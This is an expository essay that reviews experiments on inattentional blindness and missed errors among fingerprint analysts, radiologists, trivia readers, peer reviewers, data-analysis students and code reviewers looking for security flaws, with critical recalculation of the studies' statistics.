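Fingerprint analysts, who decide whether two prints came from the same source, produced the opposite result. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), 40 professional analysts and 40 novices compared six pairs of prints while thinking aloud, and the last pair contained a gorilla. Half of each group was shown a centimetre-tall gorilla in a smudged or unremarkable area near the edge of the print. The other half was shown one that covered nearly the whole print and looked like a patch of thicker ridges. Analysts and novices noticed the small gorilla at similar rates (6 of 20 and 4 of 20), but only 2 of 20 analysts noticed the large one, compared with 9 of 20 novices.

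The analysts were not careless. They judged 93% of the pairs correctly, against 69% for the novices, and spent an average of 108 seconds on the last pair, against 55. Robson and Tangen think they missed the large gorilla because of their skill. Ridges look thicker when a finger presses harder, which says nothing about whose finger it was, so analysts learn to see through differences in thickness. An experienced programmer might similarly learn to skim past logging lines, because they rarely change what a function does. (A programmer who has once had to clean up after a leak might read them first.)

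This result calls for caution too. The difference is no longer significant if one counts only people who mentioned the gorilla during the trial. Robson and Tangen prefer the looser count, which adds people who mentioned it only when questioned, because everyone it includes could describe the gorilla accurately. They also started with three competing hypotheses, and almost any difference between the groups would have fitted one of them. Finally, the analysts were about twice as old as the novices. Robson and Tangen reply that age or motivation should have affected detection of both gorillas in the same direction, which is reasonable, but that argument depends on results from groups of 20.

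*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of experts with novices, covering 1,153 people. The table shows some of these comparisons, along with the later fingerprint results.

| Experts | Their task | Unexpected item | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Find lung nodules | Gorilla | 4 of 24 (17%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
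| Basketball players | Count passes | Gorilla | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Police officers | Carry out a traffic stop | Gun on dashboard | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Advanced life support providers | Judge a resuscitation | Disconnected oxygen supply | 13 of 43 (30%) | 11 of 56 (20%) |
| Paramedics with driver training | Judge whether a road scene is safe | Pedestrian | 36 of 65 (55%) | 40 of 95 (42%) |
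| Paramedics with driver training | Judge whether a road scene is safe | Garbage bin | 0 of 32 (0%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Infantry who monitor CCTV | Watch a film of a crime | Woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 17 of 43 (40%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Anesthesiologists | Score abnormalities in a surgery video | Head movement or leaking catheter | 10 of 31 (32%) | 28 of 46 (61%) |
| Fingerprint analysts | Match prints | Small gorilla | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
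| Fingerprint analysts | Match prints | Large gorilla | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Across the 14 comparisons, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected item. The combined odds ratio was 1.33, so the odds of noticing were a third higher for experts, though their rate of noticing was only about 1.16 times that of novices (44% against 38%). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit from expertise, no benefit, or a small disadvantage. One correction for publication bias reduced the odds ratio to 1.06.

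Results also vary between studies. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that the true odds ratio in a new setting could plausibly lie between 0.26 and 6.76, so experts might do much worse than novices in one job and much better in another. Most of the studies had too few participants to show whether experts did better or worse. Reliably detecting an odds ratio of 1.33 would take more than 1,000 participants, and the median study had 73.

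Ekelund and colleagues doubt that most experts find their main task easy enough to have attention to spare, which is the usual argument for why they should notice more. Experts do better than novices, but the task may still take all their attention. The radiologists in the gorilla experiment found only about 55% of the nodules, and those in the breast-mass experiment found 58%. Counting passes could be much closer to automatic for someone who has played basketball for 12 years. The fingerprint analysts don't fit the usual argument well, since they were far more accurate than the novices but noticed the large gorilla less. They also took twice as long, though, so they may have been working harder.

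A narrower attentional set better explains the fingerprint result. It also fits the road scenes, where none of the trained drivers noticed the garbage bin. As experts learn what matters in an image, they look at less of it. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. Searching this way is efficient for finding nodules, but it makes radiologists less likely to see anything in the remaining tissue.

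Ekelund and colleagues split the comparisons by whether the unexpected item was relevant to the experts' field. The odds ratio was lower for relevant items (1.13) than for irrelevant ones such as gorillas (2.10), but the difference could easily be chance, and they warn against reading much into it. Still, knowing the field is clearly not enough. In the CCTV experiment in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014), infantry personnel were no better than members of the public at noticing the woman with the parcel, although watching for such things was part of their work. In *The dark side of visual awareness in sport* (Furley, Memmert and Heller, 2010), people watched a basketball attack while concentrating on one defender, and then decided where to pass. Four of 13 competitive players overlooked the best person to pass to, an unguarded teammate standing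 near that defender.

Whether experts notice an unexpected item seems to depend on whether the item, or the place where it appears, is relevant to the job they are doing at that moment, not just on whether it belongs to their field. Breast masses and swollen lymph nodes both belong to radiology, but the radiologists looking for nodules reported the lymph nodes far more often. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its most senior programmer will notice the most while checking something else. Reading code may also differ from searching an image, as may reading a radiology report. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) tested physicians on reading such a report.

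### Second findings and rare ones

Radiologists also miss things they are looking for. After finding one abnormality in an image, they become more likely to overlook another. Researchers first called this satisfaction of search, on the theory that people stopped looking because they were satisfied with what they had found. They now call it a subsequent search miss, since stopping early does not explain every case. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites eye-tracking evidence that radiologists often look at the second abnormality and still don't report it.

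In a typical subsequent search miss, a searcher finds one target and then misses another known target, often of the same type, such as a second nodule. For example, a reviewer told to look for security flaws might find one near the top of a file and then miss a leaked password further down. Inattentional blindness requires no earlier find, and the missed item is not something the searcher was looking for.

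To measure subsequent search misses, researchers can keep the instructions the same and compare how often people find an abnormality with and without another one present. To measure inattentional blindness, they can show people the same image with different instructions.

The breast-mass experiment did the second of these, but its result could still include some subsequent search misses, because radiologists had probably clicked on several nodules before they reached the mass. Williams and colleagues argue against this because the mass was not a target and the radiologists who missed it did not finish significantly sooner than those who reported it (122 seconds on average, compared with 145). They concede that the time comparison needs more data. A better argument is that the second group saw the same nodules in the same scan and nearly all of them found the mass. But that group only had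 to tick a box for nodules, while the first group had to mark each one. A scan with a breast mass and no nodules would have tested this better.

People also miss a target more often when it is rare, even if they know exactly what they are looking for. Part of the reason may be that rarity makes it sensible to say yes less often. The signal detection model from the laboratory experiments shows how large this effect could be. If a fraction p of the images contain a target, and the searcher wants to give as many correct answers as possible, the best bias is:

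c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Suppose that sensitivity (d′) is 2. When half of the images contain a target, the best bias is 0, and the searcher catches 84% of the targets. When only 1% contain one, the best bias is about 2.3, and the same searcher, with the same eyesight and attention, catches 10%. The calculation exaggerates the problem for real airport baggage screeners, who should treat a missed weapon as much worse than a needless bag search, but they would still miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rarer. Screeners who almost never find anything might also search less patiently.

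Telling people to look for an item should remove inattentional blindness, but it doesn't reduce the rare-target effect, which occurs when people are already looking for the item. If one file in a thousand contains a leaked password, a reviewer assigned to find leaked passwords may still miss it.

### Computer marks on images

Some radiologists now read images with software that marks suspicious areas. The marks should help them find what the software detects, but they could also draw attention away from everything else.

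The total number of abnormalities found can hide such an effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, the software marks 80. Without the software, radiologists find 75% of both groups, or 75 cancers. With it, they find 90% of the marked cancers but only 50% of the unmarked ones, or 72 plus 10. The total rises from 75 to 82, even though the number of unmarked cancers found falls from 15 to 10. To detect this drop, a trial has to measure the share of unmarked cancers that radiologists find and compare it with the share they find when reading the same cancers, or similar ones, without marks.

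Experiments with surgeons offer some indirect evidence. Hults and colleagues describe a study by Dixon and co-authors (2013) in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Some saw an ordinary camera picture, and others saw it with computer-drawn outlines of structures such as arteries and optic nerves. The model also contained a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, which nobody had mentioned. The outlines made steering more accurate, but 1 of the 15 people who had them noticed at least one of the unexpected items, compared with 12 of the 17 who saw the ordinary picture.

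Two other experiments suggest that covering or outshining the rest of the picture is not the only way the outlines make people miss things. In one by Marcus and co-authors, 9 of 10 people without computer guidance noticed a surgical clip, compared with 4 of 10 when the guidance was on a separate screen, where it could not cover anything. Hughes-Hallett and co-authors had surgeons watch a video of an operation, so that they did not have to handle any equipment, and found that the overlay made no real difference. However, having to count the instruments' movements reduced the share who noticed a stray swab from 47% to 8%. The extra work of using the guidance may therefore have caused much of the drop in detection in the other experiments. These results may not carry over to radiologists, because a mark showing a possible cancer gives them less guidance to follow but a stronger reason to look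 at one spot.

Software can catch some lapses. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 article on mammography, describes a 44-year-old woman whose mammogram a radiologist read as normal on a particularly busy day. Software later marked a suspicious area in her right breast. The article recommends AI as a second reader because fatigue and distraction don't affect it. That is a good reason to use AI to find more of what it already detects, but little evidence that it would catch other kinds of abnormalities. Drew, who also worked on the breast-mass study, told the University of Utah that AI is only good at detecting what it has been taught to detect.

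General-purpose AI models can describe a much wider range of findings, but a narrow assignment can limit what they report as well. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When the instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in between 8% and 53% of scenarios, depending on the model. (They never mentioned it when the instruction was to report only the nodule, but that is simply obedience.)

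Shin built these scenarios from templates and used other language models to score the answers, and newer models have since overtaken the ones in this test. The gap varied from minimal to complete across the seven models in the wider study. But the result suggests that a hospital should word the second reader's assignment carefully. If the radiologist and the software are both working on the nodule, they may both leave out the breast mass.

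## Experiments on people reading text and data

People read code and prose more or less in order and have to understand one part to follow the next, which could make them less likely to miss things than people searching an image. Radiologists in one study searched only about a quarter of the lung tissue, but readers look at most of the words. Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, tracked people's eyes as they read single sentences and found that they looked directly at the words of interest 78% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of word. Someone reading 500 lines of code would probably skip more. Still, if readers look at most of the text, more of their misses should come from failing to take in what they looked at.

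### A stray sentence in a radiology report

Kates and colleagues adapted the lung-scan gorilla experiment to prose. They gave 90 physicians, none of them radiologists, four written radiology reports and three minutes for each. The physicians had to describe any abnormalities, grade their severity and suggest a next step. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence in the body of one report, between sentences about the bones and the spine. For 46 physicians, chosen at random, it described a normal eye examination: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." A scan can't show how pupils react to light. The other 44 got a line from the television show *Doctor Who* warning them not to blink.

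Thirty-three of the 44 physicians (75%) marked or mentioned the television quotation, but only 10 of the 46 (22%) marked or mentioned the eye examination. One person wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. Only one said they would contact the radiology department.

This is compatible with the laboratory finding that people notice unexpected objects more often when they resemble what they are attending to, even though the eye examination looked much more like the rest of the report than the quotation did. The physicians were looking for abnormal findings. The eye examination was a normal one, written in the same flat style as the sentence before it, which said that the bones were free of lesions, so it resembled the material they could safely skim.

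The 22% may understate how many physicians noticed the eye examination. Kates and colleagues never asked directly whether anyone had seen something odd, and physicians had little reason to list a normal examination as an abnormality. A physician could have noticed it, assumed somebody had pasted it in from another document, and moved on. The study also lacked a proper full-attention control. People who helped pilot it found the inserted text easily when told to look for it, but Kates and colleagues give no numbers for this.

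The faculty physicians, with a median of 19 years in practice, detected the inserted sentence more often than the residents did (17 of 28, or 61%, against 26 of 60, or 43%). Kates and colleagues conclude that detection did not depend on training, but the samples are too small to show that. The data are compatible with a faculty detection rate anywhere from about 5 percentage points below the residents' rate to 39 points above it. The reported rates by specialty were 68% in emergency medicine, 44% in internal medicine and 39% in family medicine, and these differences could also be due to chance.

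### Looking for one kind of error

Schotter and colleagues tested whether the kind of error people expect changes how they read, or only what they report. In their first experiment, 48 people read sentences for comprehension and then proofread others for misspellings that produced non-words, such as "trcak" for "track". In the second, another 48 people did the same, but the misspellings produced real words that made no sense in the sentence, such as "trial" for "trail". A third of the proofreading sentences contained an error.

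The researchers measured eye movements on correctly spelled words. Some were common and others rare ("metal" or "alloy"), and some were easy to predict from the sentence while others were not (a gardener pulling up "weeds" or "roses"). People usually spend longer on rare or unpredictable words. The table shows how much longer, in milliseconds, including any time spent rereading the word.

| Errors people were proofreading for | Extra time on rare words: reading | Extra time on rare words: proofreading | Extra time on unpredictable words: reading | Extra time on unpredictable words: proofreading |
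|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-words ("trcak") | 16 | 51 | 22 | 17 |
| Wrong words ("trial") | 8 | 63 | 21 | 75 |

People proofreading for misspellings such as "trcak" and people proofreading for wrong words such as "trial" both lingered on rare words, but only the second group also spent more extra time on unpredictable ones. That makes sense, because a misspelling is visible in the word itself, while a wrong word can be recognized only from the words around it. If proofreaders had just been reading everything more carefully, the extra time on unpredictable words should have grown in both experiments. The correctly spelled words were the same in both, so the difference can't come from people stopping at errors they had found, and the task must have changed how they processed error-free text.

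The change for unpredictable words showed up only when rereading was included, so people seem to have checked the meaning only on a second look. Schotter and colleagues also did not test whether people looking for errors like "trcak" would miss errors like "trial", which is the question that matters most for unexpected defects. Their results make such misses plausible, but a direct test would have to put both kinds of error in the same text and assign people to look for one of them.

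Other reading tasks can reduce processing much further. Schotter and colleagues describe an experiment by Rayner and Raney (1996) in which readers spent 53 milliseconds longer on rare words than on common ones when reading for comprehension, but only 1 millisecond longer when searching the passage for a particular word. Readers who were searching could apparently reject a word by its appearance without fully identifying it. A reviewer who scans a function for the word `sorted` may process the other lines in much the same way. In *One page of text*, a study of different ways of reading a full page, people understood less when they were checking the spelling, although they took longer.

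People can miss errors even when they are looking for them. Schotter's participants caught 89% of the non-words and 81% of the wrong words, with one short sentence on the screen at a time and no time limit. People who don't report an error may have noticed it and kept quiet, but there is some evidence against this for grammar errors. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* cites an eye-tracking study in which transposition errors disrupted people's eye movements only in the sentences they judged to be ungrammatical. If people had noticed the errors they didn't report, those errors should have disrupted their eye movements too.

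Studies disagree on whether already knowing a text makes its errors easier to find. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes some studies in which people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had read it before, and another in which they caught fewer errors. The kind of familiarity may matter. People who had typed out a passage became better at noticing its misspellings, while people who had written their own essay from the information in it did not.

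### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although many of them know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson (1981), who warned participants that some questions might be faulty. Participants still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as though nothing were wrong, despite having the relevant knowledge. The error rate was 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked whether these were true or false.

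Readers miss the wrong name only if it is close to the right one. Nobody missed the error in a version in which Nixon took the animals. Readers make more errors when the wrong name is related in meaning to the correct one or sounds similar to it. One explanation is that people compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and accept the sentence if enough of it matches. "Moses" fits well enough with animals, an ark and the Bible for readers to accept it.

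Reder and Kusbit tested another possible explanation, that people notice the mistake but answer anyway out of politeness. They told some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small inconsistencies. If people were noticing the mistake and choosing to overlook it, answering literally should have been easier because they could skip that step. Instead, the participants told to answer literally were slower and made more errors.

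Speckmann and Unkelbach tried to make the correct response as easy as possible in four experiments with 914 people in all. In the first, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Every question had a "can't say" option, which the instructions said was correct for any question that could not be answered. The students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for only 39%. Some of these errors must reflect ignorance, because similar students answered only about 70% of open questions about the underlying facts correctly. Later experiments offered money for correct answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly.

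The students may also have missed faulty questions because they were reluctant to object. They caught 39% of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for 11% of the sound ones. In the signal detection model from the laboratory experiments, these rates give a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a bias of about 0.8 towards treating a question as sound. People with the same sensitivity and no bias would have caught about 69% of the faulty questions, but would also have rejected 31% of the sound ones. These estimates are rough because they use averages over people who probably differed a lot. The instructions said only that unanswerable questions might appear, so the students had no reason to expect half the questions to be faulty.

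The participants failed to recognize an error even though they had the knowledge needed to spot it. This is not strictly inattentional blindness, because they knew that something might be wrong and the name was part of the question they were answering. Text offers many opportunities for this kind of failure. A reviewer who knows that encoding does not protect a password could still approve `encode_password` where the program needed `encrypt_password`, because the line looks about right.

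Speckmann and Unkelbach review findings on who misses such errors and when. Cantor and Marsh found that expertise reduces the illusion, which is more encouraging than the mixed results for experts searching images. Song and Schwarz found that people fall for it less when the question is harder to process. If that holds outside the laboratory, smooth and well-formatted AI output could make such errors easier to miss, but these experiments did not use AI output.

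Spotting one mistake doesn't seem to make people read more carefully. *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* (Hsu and Kaiser, 2025) reports three studies that added a second error, such as a typo or a missing word, to sentences with a Moses-type mistake. The second error appeared to distract people from the first, and there was no clear sign that noticing it made them process the sentence more deeply. This resembles radiologists' subsequent search misses. A reviewer who has just corrected a misspelled variable name may feel more alert than they are.

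### Errors planted in scientific papers

Scientific peer reviewers resemble code reviewers much more than people answering trivia questions do, because they have relevant expertise and read a long technical document to find what is wrong with it. Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with planted defects.

In a 1998 study led by William Baxt, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript full of major and minor errors, according to the physicians' blog KevinMD (2013). Fiona Godlee and her colleagues published a similar test the same year, in which they inserted eight errors into a paper. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and many found none.

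The largest of these tests used reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers on randomised trials. They sent the papers to reviewers one at a time, months apart. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

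*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

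Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training and another received a package to study at home. Both covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. On the second paper, the trained groups found, on average, about one more of the nine major errors than the untrained group did (3.14 with the package and 2.96 with the training day, against 2.13). On the third paper, about six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead (3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. More than 80% of the people in each trained group had expected their reviews to improve.

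Like the fabricated references found in accepted papers, these results show that reviewers miss serious defects, but they reveal very little about why. The reviewers were doing an open-ended assessment, so they had no single assigned check to distract them, and flaws in a trial's methods are what a reviewer should expect. Some may not have known enough statistics to recognise a particular flaw. Others may have skimmed, or noticed the flaw and thought it too small to mention. Schroter and colleagues also suspect that some stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper, which would be reasonable but would mean that those reviewers could have found more errors than they reported.

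The effect of training does not show whether reviewers miss flaws because they lack knowledge or because they are not looking for them. A course on appraising trials teaches people what biased randomisation is and also reminds them to look for it. To separate these explanations, researchers could later show reviewers each passage they had passed over and ask whether anything was wrong with it. Reviewers who recognised the flaw at once must have had the knowledge. Those who did not would probably have missed it however carefully they had read.

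Research on experience is similarly inconclusive. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most measures of background, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict higher ratings. Editors' ratings do not directly measure how many errors a reviewer finds, but in a separate study in *JAMA*, Callaham found that highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated ones. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews.

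### A gorilla in the data

None of the peer review studies varied what reviewers were looking for. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, varied this for students analysing data. They made up a dataset of the body mass index and one day's step count of 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a waving gorilla.

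One group of students was given three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and was also asked what else they could conclude. The other group was asked only what they could conclude from the dataset. Students without hypotheses were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (P = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe this as "almost five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates how many times more likely an outcome is when that outcome is common. If a quarter of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the other group found it, which is about two and a half times the rate.

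The comparison included only 33 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A second analysis, of 44 students, compared how often each group gave up early or never attempted the exercise. The odds of this were about twice as high for students with hypotheses, though the difference could be due to chance. The main comparison seems to have left those students out, since it included 11 fewer people, so its two groups may have differed in persistence as well as in their instructions. Students with hypotheses also had three more questions to answer, and might have explored less simply because they had more work.

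More importantly, many of the students who missed the gorilla never drew the plot that would have shown it. They could test all three hypotheses by calculation alone, and Yanai and Lercher say that students with hypotheses very often skipped the plot. Those misses were not inattentional blindness, because the gorilla was never in view. The assignment seems to have affected which views of the data students produced. The same can happen in code review. In the customer export example, a reviewer who checked the sort order by running the function and opening the output file would never see the password, because it is in the log.

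Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected to the experiment in *The data-hypothesis relationship*. They argued that a gorilla has no bearing on health data, so missing it is no more a scientific failure than a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. They compared the design to a magician's misdirection, in which the experimenter hides something, distracts people and then reveals what they missed. They also argued that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, since even a vague hunch about what might be interesting guides what a person looks at.

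Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, replied that the distraction was intentional, because they wanted to test whether hypotheses distract people. They used the gorilla only to record whether students had plotted the data, which matters because plotting reveals clusters, outliers and misleading trends. They also accused their critics of stretching the word "hypothesis" to cover any expectation, when scientists use it for an idea they set out to test. Felin and colleagues disagreed, arguing in *Data bias* that data mean nothing until an observer brings a question to them.

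Yanai and Lercher have the stronger argument about the design. A defect can be worth finding even if it is unrelated to the assigned question, as a leaked password is to sort order or a gorilla is to step counts. But the critics are right that people still have expectations when they aren't given hypotheses. Reviewers told to report anything wrong still rely on their own ideas of what tends to go wrong. A programmer who has never thought about what ends up in a log may not open it, whether told to check the sort order or to report anything wrong.

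## Experiments on programmers reviewing code

In most software teams, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes live. The author submits the change through an online tool that shows the old and new versions side by side, and reviewers read it when they have time. Reviewers can comment on particular lines or on the whole change, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

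Without prompting, reviewers mostly comment on how easy the code is to read and modify. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that such issues account for most of the problems that review fixes, and that a change to an open-source project gets only two or three comments on average. Security seems to get less attention. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), Braz and Bacchelli asked 182 practitioners which issues they focus on when reviewing. Nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where it matters. Once the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. Some probably gave the answer that sounded right, but others may check for security and have forgotten to list it.

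### Two flaws in a registration form

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how much reviewers miss when nobody mentions security. The researchers planted two security flaws in 160 lines of code for registering website users, then had 150 people, most of them professional programmers, review it.

The first flaw is much like the password line in the customer export example. To register someone, the program sends the database a command containing the person's email address and password. If the database reports an error, the program copies the whole command, including the password, into a log.

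The second flaw is in how the program protects stored passwords. A program can store a hash of each password, which is a fixed-length string that is hard to turn back into the password. When the user logs in, the program hashes whatever they type and compares the two strings. The planted code used MD5, an old and very fast hash function, so someone who steals the hashes can try enormous numbers of likely passwords until one matches. A reviewer can find the first flaw by tracing the password through the code, but has to know that MD5 is weak to find the second.

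The researchers randomly assigned participants to four sets of instructions. They told everyone to take the review seriously and to assume that the code ran and passed its tests. One group received no other instructions. The other three also learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability, and two of these groups had to work through a security checklist.

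| Instructions | Participants | Found the leaking error message | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The preprint prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

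The first group was small, so the true rate of finding the leak without a security instruction could be as high as about 16%. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the first row and the others.

People often misread the size of this effect, and the paper's abstract encourages them to. It says that asking reviewers to focus on security "increases eight times the probability of vulnerability detection". But the eight is an odds ratio. Each participant had two flaws to find, so the 33 people without a security instruction had 66 chances between them and the other 117 had 234:

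detection rate without the instruction: 8/66 = 12.1%

detection rate with it: 127/234 = 54.3%

ratio of the rates: 54.3/12.1 = 4.5

odds ratio: (127/107) / (8/58) = 8.6

The share of people who found at least one flaw rose from 24% (8 of 33) to 72% (84 of 117). The share roughly tripled, while the odds, meaning the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't, rose about eightfold (odds ratio 7.95).

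The results also differed between the flaws, which neither average shows. Among people told only to focus on security, the detection rate was about three times as high as in the first group for the weak hash and 15 times as high for the leak, although the figure of 15 depends on a single person in the first group.

### What the security instruction changed

Mack and Rock's subtraction from the flashed-cross experiments also applies here. Inattention to security accounts for about 43 percentage points of the misses for the leak (46% minus 3%) and 40 points for the weak hash (61% minus 21%). The remaining misses, 54 points for the leak and 39 for the hash, come from reviewers who would have missed the flaw even if they had been looking for security problems.

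The participants' explanations suggest that the remaining misses had different causes. Among people told only to focus on security, those who missed the hash mostly said they lacked knowledge or experience, while those who missed the leak more often said they had overlooked it. "Focus on security" is still a broad instruction, and a reviewer can follow it by checking only how the program stores passwords, without reading what it does after a database error. A narrower instruction, such as "check what goes into the logs", would probably have helped more participants find the leak.

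The subtraction assumes that the instruction changed what participants paid attention to, not what they knew. That is mostly reasonable, since nobody learns that MD5 is weak from reading a definition of a vulnerability. But participants worked online and could look things up, and one person with a checklist searched Google for how strong MD5 was. People told to think about security have more reason to search, so some of the 40 points for the hash may reflect what they learned during the review.

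The bigger limitation is that the first group's review was open-ended, so its members chose what to attend to instead of checking a competing property assigned to them. Nine of them said they missed the leak because they were focusing on something other than security, and one described working on structure, readability and architecture. The experiment therefore meets only part of the standard for blaming inattention. The researchers planted the flaws and had a comparison group that was looking for them, but they did not control what the first group was looking for.

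A reviewer asked only to confirm that a function sorts customers might do worse than the first group, because the assignment takes up attention that would otherwise go to the rest of the code. But a reviewer asked to check that registration works might trace the password through the program and do better. A fifth group asked to check registration would have settled this.

Dropouts are a smaller concern. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish. If people who knew little about security tended to quit when asked to look for security flaws, the instruction would appear more effective than it was. But the group without the instruction ended up the smallest of the four, so there is no sign that the instruction drove large numbers away.

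### Why the checklists did not help

The longer checklist was abridged from a widely used one, and its 22 items included one for each planted flaw. The shorter checklist had seven items, all relevant to the code under review. Participants had to answer every item, and the software warned them about any they left blank. Yet 22 of the 41 people with the seven-item list missed the leak.

Braz and colleagues found no significant benefit from either checklist over the security instruction alone, and they recommend keeping reviews simple. Their results are good evidence that neither checklist has an effect nearly as large as the instruction's, but they don't rule out a smaller, useful benefit. Depending on the flaw and the checklist, the estimates are compatible with anything from about a third of the odds of detection with the instruction alone to about four times those odds.

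Participants' comments were mixed on whether the list helped. One person noticed what the program was writing to the log only after an item on the list prompted them to go back and check. Others had already found the flaw, or read the list only after finishing the review. Several said the list did not help them with the hash because they did not know enough. An item asking whether the hash function is strong enough does not help a reviewer who wrongly believes that it is, as with one of these participants, who had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice.

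### A warning after the review

An earlier experiment distinguishes more directly between reviewers who don't look for a vulnerability and those who don't know how to recognize one, because it gave the same people a second chance to find it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed code for managing employees' vacations without being told that the study was about security. They then answered questions about their security knowledge and habits. Finally, the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again.

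Each participant reviewed code with one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. One was SQL injection, in which the program pastes the user's text directly into a database command. A user who enters part of a command instead of an employee number can then retrieve other people's records. The other was a failure to check that a number is in a sensible range, which means a user can gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Both versions of the code also contained an ordinary bug, a mistake in handling an unusual case (a "corner case").

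| | SQL injection | Missing number check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the vulnerability in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |
| Found the ordinary bug | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |

Programmers clearly don't ignore security altogether when nobody mentions it. In an open-ended review, 65% found the SQL injection, whereas in the later experiment only 3% found the leaking error message. SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in a popular webcomic, and those who found it often said that it was common and easy to spot. The missing number check has no such familiar appearance, although the remedy is much the same: check what the user has entered before using it. (The paper describes reviewers as seven times more likely to find the SQL injection. This is another odds ratio, and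 the rate was about three times as high.)

Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it after the warning, so they must have had the knowledge to recognise it. Most of the 13 said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Three said they had lacked confidence, and Braz and colleagues explain that such people had noticed the problem the first time but were not sure it was one. Because they did not report it, counting only comments would make it look as if they had not seen it.

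For the missing number check, the warning helped only 7 of the 52 people who had missed it. We can compare this with the 2022 experiment by asking what share of the people who would otherwise have missed each flaw found it once they were looking for security problems:

| Flaw | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|
| Weak hash | 50% |
| SQL injection | 46% |
| Leaking error message | 45% |
| Missing number check | 13% |

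The figures for the hash and the leak are estimates from comparing separate groups, and they assume that the security instruction didn't make anyone miss a flaw they would otherwise have found. The comparison is rough, but getting people to think about security prevented about half of the misses for three of the four flaws. It helped little with the fourth, which doesn't look like a security problem.

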